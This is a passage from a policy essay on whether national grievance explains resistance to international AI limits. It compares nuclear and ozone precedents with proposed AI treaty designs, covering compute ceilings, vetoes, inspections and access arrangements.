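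Grievance does not explain the gap in optimism very well. The other optimistic countries include Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore, which were colonies, but also Thailand, which was not. They share with China several decades of fast growth, in which new technology arrived along with higher incomes. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, Canada, Australia and Britain are as pessimistic as the United States, or nearly so, and the lack of a historical grievance like the Opium Wars is not a plausible explanation for Canada's pessimism.

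Excitement about AI doesn't amount to opposition to limits either. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of people worldwide who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI rose from 55 to 59 percent, while the share who were nervous about it also rose, to 52 percent, so many people evidently feel both. In 2025 Pew Research Center found that people across 25 countries were more concerned than excited about AI, and that more of them trusted their own country or the European Union to regulate it than trusted the United States or China. Many of these countries have no history of humiliation, so a dislike of American or Chinese rules for AI is not limited to countries that do.

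Pollsters have asked less about restraint itself, at least in ways that allow comparison between countries. Stanford HAI reports that 41 percent of Americans surveyed thought government regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27 percent thought it would go too far. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans in June how important it was for their country to lead in AI. Neither question measures whether people would give up some of that lead for a limit that also bound China, and there seems to be no comparable Chinese poll.

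### The same history and a different policy

China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, although its historical grievances had not changed. Stanford SCCEI dates the state media's heavy promotion of the Century of Humiliation to the early 1990s, so Beijing was promoting the narrative more just as it became more willing to accept limits. If the narrative controlled policy, China should have become less willing.

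The Party probably promoted the history to restore its authority at home after the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and joined the treaty partly to repair its reputation abroad. Few Chinese citizens followed nuclear diplomacy, so the two policies rarely conflicted. AI would be harder to separate from the history, because ordinary people use it every day and Xi has linked it to the industrial revolution.

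South Korea's colonial grievance is as strong as China's or India's. Korean media often compare Japanese rule with the Holocaust, the Asan Forum reviewer writes, and in 2013 Japan was less popular in South Korea than North Korea was. The government then kept refusing a summit with Japan, even though this could have damaged its alliance with the United States. Yet South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and soon gave up a secret weapons programme under American pressure, despite having a hostile North Korea next door.

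Alliances and rivalries explain these countries' choices better than historical grievances do. South Korea's grievance clearly affected its relations with Japan, but the country still accepted an unequal nuclear limit because it depended on the protection of its American alliance. India had no such guarantee and did not accept one. India resents past denials of technology at least as much as China does, but in February 2026 it joined an American-led supply group while China was turning down American chips.

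### The American refusal

In September 2026, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both rejected an AI slowdown by pointing to the race with China. Trump tells a story of national victimhood, in which foreign countries cheated American workers out of their factories, but he did not use that story to reject the slowdown.

American politicians have also demanded equality in arms control when they thought they had less than their share. The first agreement on long-range missiles, in 1972, let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, although the Americans had more warheads. Congress then asked that any future treaty not hold the United States to lower levels than the Soviet Union. Larson describes officials and members of Congress who became obsessed with numbers even though the country already had more than enough weapons to destroy its opponent. An Indian or Chinese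 diplomat making the same demand would probably have cited colonial history to explain it, and outsiders would probably have believed the explanation.

So a country can refuse restraint, and even complain about unequal terms, without any memory of humiliation. This doesn't prove that the memory has no effect on countries that have it, just as lung cancer in people who never smoked doesn't prove that smoking is harmless. But it does reduce how much of those countries' resistance must be attributed to the memory.

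### Grievances that nobody voices

Governments mostly invoke historical injustice when they are refusing something. A government that has just accepted a limit has little reason to complain about it, and good reason not to remind its public of old humiliations.

Suppose a hundred countries have the same grievance. Eighty accept a limit, and four of those mention the grievance when they sign. Twenty refuse, and fifteen of those mention it. The grievance cannot explain why only twenty refused, because all hundred countries had it. But a researcher who searched for speeches about the grievance would find nineteen, fifteen of them from countries that refused, and might well conclude that grievance leads to refusal.

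This selection problem affects AI too. Journalists asked Beijing about the slowdown calls because China matters to the outcome. Hardly anybody asked Algeria or Vietnam, which have colonial grievances but no frontier models to slow down. The UAE's lack of a grievance may have made American conditions on its chips easier to accept. Or its government may avoid dwelling on past British gunboat attacks on its coast because it needs American chips.

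A country's refusal to accept a limit can also create a grievance. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear device in 1974, and foreign suppliers then cut off its access to nuclear technology. Indians now remember the denial as a wrong that explains their distrust of such rules, although that distrust existed before the denial.

Researchers could avoid some of this by measuring each country's grievance before it makes a decision. They could use Miller's collection of UN speeches, which starts in 1993 and covers nearly every government each year. They could then check whether the states that sounded most aggrieved from 1993 to 1995 were slower to sign the 1996 test ban, allowing for wealth, alliances and the threats they faced.

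### Belief, public anger and bargaining

When leaders believe a grievance narrative, it probably has the most effect on how they interpret foreign proposals. Readers in Xu and Zhao's study became quicker to suspect that foreigners wanted to slow China's rise, and an American company's call for an AI slowdown is especially likely to arouse that suspicion. China's private order against Nvidia's H20 chips may be an example, though the chip controls alone gave officials reason to be suspicious. But China's decisions of 1992 and 1996 show that leaders can believe this history and still sign arms control treaties.

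Governments seem able to manage public anger more easily than warnings about nationalism suggest. The experiments found small effects, and Weiss and Dafoe's respondents accepted restraint when told it would bring later benefits. Beijing also has not publicly vowed to refuse every limit on AI, so accepting some limits would not mean backing down from an explicit threat.

India had a test of this in 2008, when left-wing parties withdrew their support from Manmohan Singh's government because they thought the nuclear deal with Washington would make India subservient to the United States. Singh survived the confidence vote by 275 to 256 and went ahead with the deal. His party won many more seats at the election the next year. An appeal to national dignity came close to stopping the agreement, but the pressure came from members of parliament, and voters did not punish the government for ignoring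 it.

Bargaining explains some of the arms control record best. India dropped its objection to special exceptions once it received one in 2008, even though the rules had become no fairer. The ozone case is less clear. The fund that persuaded China and India to join also answered their complaint about who should pay, so their objections would have faded whether they were sincere or a bargaining tactic.

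Masterson's experiments give a reason to doubt that payment always works. People who feel humiliated are less sensitive to costs, so an offer of chips or money may have less effect on them than on someone who is only pretending to be offended. Beijing's conduct in the autumn of 2026 doesn't show whether its sense of grievance is sincere. Its spokespeople didn't mention historical grievances when they responded to calls for an AI slowdown, but no government had yet offered China anything in return for slowing down.

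## What form of AI restraint would meet the charge of discrimination?

Suppose a leading country has 100 units of compute and a latecomer has 50. Their governments could freeze both totals, let each grow by 10 percent a year, or agree on a common ceiling of 120.

| Rule | Leader after five years | Latecomer after five years | Gap | Who objects most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | 100 | 50 | 50 | Latecomer |
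| Growth of 10 percent a year | 161 | 80.5 | 80.5 | Latecomer |
| Common ceiling of 120 | 120 | Up to 120 | Down to zero | Leader |

The freeze and the growth rule both keep the ratio at two to one, but the growth rule widens the gap from 50 units to about 81. If compute works like warships, where the ratio roughly decides who wins, the growth rule leaves the latecomer no worse off. If each unit runs the same number of AI researchers, the leader gains twice as many new researchers as the latecomer.

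Under the common ceiling, the latecomer has to grow by 19 percent a year to reach 120 in five years, and it needs a supplier willing to sell it the chips. If American chip controls stayed in force, a common ceiling could affect China much as a freeze would.

The objections change when the latecomer's models are already close to the leader's. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, a small gap compared with the one in chips. A ban on training anything better than today's best model would let China draw level in perhaps seven months. The United States would lose the longer lead that its extra chips might have given it, so Washington would be the one to call the limit unfair. Beijing would still object to a freeze on chips, because twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model. India, which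 has no model near the frontier, could object to a freeze on either models or chips.

### One ceiling and two vetoes

One of the most detailed drafts of an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that fears superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at every mental task) would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every country ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and smaller ones would not. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Latecomers could easily reach the 10^24 limit, since a thousand H100 chips could perform that many operations in about a month.

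This draft would seem discriminatory to an Indian diplomat, but much less so to a Chinese one. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, each with a veto. Before any training run in the middle band, a developer would have to show the treaty's staff all its code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors. By Waslekar's figures, India's language models use about 10^23 operations, which puts them in that band. China already blocks India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so India would not want to need China's permission to train a model.

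The draft also favors countries that already have large models when the agreement begins. It generally lets people keep using AI that companies trained before then, although many of those models exceed the ceiling, Grok 4 by a factor of about 500. A country without such a model could not train one afterwards, much as a country that had not tested a bomb before 1967 could not become a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. Switching off the old models would remove this inequality, but people around the world rely on them.

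Scher and colleagues defend the small council by arguing that fewer members can change the rules faster, and they would let other powerful states join later. Speed matters because better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of capability. They want to ban research into such methods for the same reason. That ban would probably hurt latecomers most, since better methods are the main way for a country with few chips to keep up.

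### Thresholds based on danger

A limit that applies once a model becomes dangerous does not depend on anyone's nationality. The Chinese scientists' 2024 red lines work this way, and so do the thresholds that Mithun MK wants India to propose.

OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company wants developers to agree on how far AI may surpass people, and to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. This could revive the charge of discrimination, because the first company to prove its safeguards would move ahead first, and it would probably be a rich American one. Sharing safety research would reduce the problem, and the leaders would give up much less than if they shared their models.

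The practical objection to limiting capabilities is that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. For this reason, Scher and colleagues chose to limit compute, though they would prefer to limit capabilities. Past treaties limited what weapons could do. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, and in 1987 they banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. But engineers could work out a bomb's yield or a missile's range beforehand. A treaty on capabilities that developers discover only after building the system would have no real precedent.

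*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests a compromise in which a compute threshold triggers audits of the model, the developer's security and its management. A network of national AI safety institutes would do the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. Latecomers would care who the auditors were. The United States launched a network of such institutes in November 2024, and neither China nor India was a founding member. An auditor from a rival country could be too strict or learn trade secrets, so a fair network would probably need auditors from several countries for each model.

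### The leader stops first

The country leading in AI could answer the charge of discrimination by slowing down before it asks others to. It could not do so alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

The ban on biological weapons is a mixed precedent. In November 1969 President Nixon unilaterally renounced American biological weapons. A treaty that applied the same ban to every member followed in 1972, and both India and China eventually joined it. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme, which was easier because the treaty had no inspections. Nixon's decision was also less risky because the United States still had nuclear weapons. An American president who paused AI would have no comparable fallback.

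A latecomer also needs to know how the limit ends. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for raising the limit. He would also let members withdraw at four months' notice. He chose four months so that members would have "enough time to stay ahead" if a country outside the agreement bought enough chips to match them. He assumes that NATO countries and China have signed, so India could well be the outsider. An Indian diplomat would read this as a clause meant to stop countries like India from catching up.

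An end date protects latecomers less than it seems to, since the NPT had one too until its members made the treaty permanent. Latecomers could ask for an AI limit that lapses unless every member agrees to renew it. But Finke notes that companies confident of the end date could spend the whole period preparing to race again.

### Access that is safe to give and hard to withdraw

At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects similar concerns from other governments. Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo backed a fund to build up poorer countries' AI capacity. In July, delegates in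 Shanghai had warned about advanced computing concentrating in rich economies (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*).

The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) suggests following the nuclear bargain, in which countries got help with peaceful energy while exporters controlled the materials for bombs. The bargain has sometimes failed. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor on the understanding that India would use it for peaceful purposes, but India used the reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Peaceful and harmful uses are harder to separate in AI, because a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them.

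The leaders could instead let foreigners use a model over the internet while keeping the model itself. They could then block dangerous requests, but also cut off everyone in a country overnight, as Washington in effect did in June 2026 when it suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. A few days later the G7, a group of rich democracies, discussed giving "trusted partners" access to American models (Stan, 2026, *China pitches free AI for the developing world*). A latecomer would reasonably ask who decides which partners to trust.

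Open models have the opposite problem, because once people have downloaded a model, nobody can take it back, even if it turns out to be dangerous. Xi Jinping proposed cooperation on open-source AI to the BRICS countries in September. Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) presents India as looking for a path between Washington and Beijing, which suggests that India does not want to depend on Chinese generosity either.

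The nuclear industry has a partial solution. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member can buy if another government cuts off its normal supply for political reasons. The member gets fuel without learning to enrich uranium. An AI version could be an international data centre that runs approved models for any member, under rules that no single government could change. Waslekar's shared laboratory could do this, but he proposes it for research in science, health and climate.

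### A seat and a vote

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the General Assembly that AI must have rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". There is also a practical argument for including more countries, which the review essay *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) considers the strongest: a regime has to be global to work, since people with bad intentions can move or hide their location.

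Chinese proposals would give the United Nations the central role in governing AI. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) does the same, and criticises export controls for weakening countries' "capability and willingness" to take part. Zeng Yi, who led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, so at least one prominent Chinese supporter of strict limits also holds that chip controls make cooperation harder. In July 2026 Beijing gave the UN a position paper, which *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026) describes as a call for equal rights over AI.

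Taking part in the talks does not seem to be enough to satisfy latecomers. India took part in the Geneva negotiations on both the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the nuclear test ban, and refused both treaties. The two superpowers had written most of the NPT's text, and Indian delegates could argue with it but not block it. China and India joined the ozone agreement after developing countries got a separate vote in its fund, though both also wanted the money.

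A similar rule could replace the two vetoes in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Members who already train frontier models would form one group and all other members a second, and major changes would need a majority in each. This need not slow the response to emergencies, because the draft already allows the head of its technical body to change a threshold for thirty days before the council has to approve. Washington and Beijing would lose their vetoes and might well refuse to join without them.

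The US–China incident channel gives other countries no role. Finland and Norway launched an appeal on 21 September for testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards, and 22 leaders supported it at the start, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. Latecomers might find it easier to accept a text that neither superpower drafted. Getting the superpowers to accept it would be difficult. The United States rejected international controls on AI at the Security Council two days after the appeal, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

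### Inspectors on both sides

For most of the Century of Humiliation, a foreigner with the title of Inspector General ran China's customs service, and much of the revenue went to pay foreign debts. A proposal to put foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres could easily remind people of this. There is also a more recent reason to be suspicious of inspectors: in the 1990s, American spies used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

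Scher and colleagues would require inspection wherever anyone keeps more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. But the treaty's staff would share information on declared training runs with the United States and China, so every other country would be revealing its work to two competitors. The United States and China would also have reason to worry, because their companies have the most valuable secrets.

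*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) lists the inspection of facilities among the core powers of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Inspection under the NPT is as unequal as the rest of the treaty, because only states without nuclear weapons have to accept it. The nuclear powers have, however, volunteered some of their civilian sites.

Mutual inspection has a much better record. Under the 1987 missile treaty, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket factory in Utah while Americans did the same at one in the Urals. Argentina and Brazil accepted each other's inspectors before they accepted the NPT. China joined the chemical weapons ban, which allows inspections of every member, and inspectors have since visited its chemical plants hundreds of times. China can evidently accept inspection, despite its memory of foreign control, when the same rules apply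 to everyone.

### No substitute for a frontier model

Powerful countries have accepted common ceilings that required them to give up more weapons than their rivals. The 1987 treaty set the ceiling at zero, and the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles while the United States destroyed 846. But both countries still had nuclear missiles on submarines and bombs on aircraft. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Advanced AI may have no ready substitute either, so major powers may be unwilling to restrict it even under a treaty that everybody considers fair.

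The same work therefore reconsiders an international monopoly, in which a single body would develop the most advanced AI. Monitoring of states would be less invasive, but they might lose some sovereignty. A monopoly would meet the charge of discrimination in principle, since no country would own the technology, but the transition could be unfair. The 1946 American plan for atomic energy would have let the United States keep its bombs until international controls were working, while requiring the Soviet Union to stop before it had built any. An AI monopoly would also require countries to settle who gives up what first.

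### Objections that no terms would meet

Some governments oppose limits without asking for fairer ones. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI in advance, and Nigeria's vice president told the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Changing the terms would probably not win over either government. Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping leaves more room for negotiation, because wider access could address it.

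A government that wants no limit at all can still complain about discrimination, since every rule is unequal in some respect. A ceiling on training runs favours countries with good engineers, a ceiling on electricity favours those with efficient chips, and a ceiling per person would give India and China each more than four times the American allowance. Negotiators could ask such a government which limit on itself it would accept. The answer is informative only if the limit would require the government to give something up and the other side might agree to it. China's 1963 proposal to abolish all nuclear weapons did not meet the second condition.

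Washington could test Beijing in a similar way in private, by offering a common ceiling on training runs, mutual inspection and enough chips to reach it. If Beijing accepted, its objection had probably been to unequal treatment. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because Chinese officials might reject fair terms because they fear the Americans would cheat, or because they agree with Gao Wen that the danger does not yet justify a general limit.
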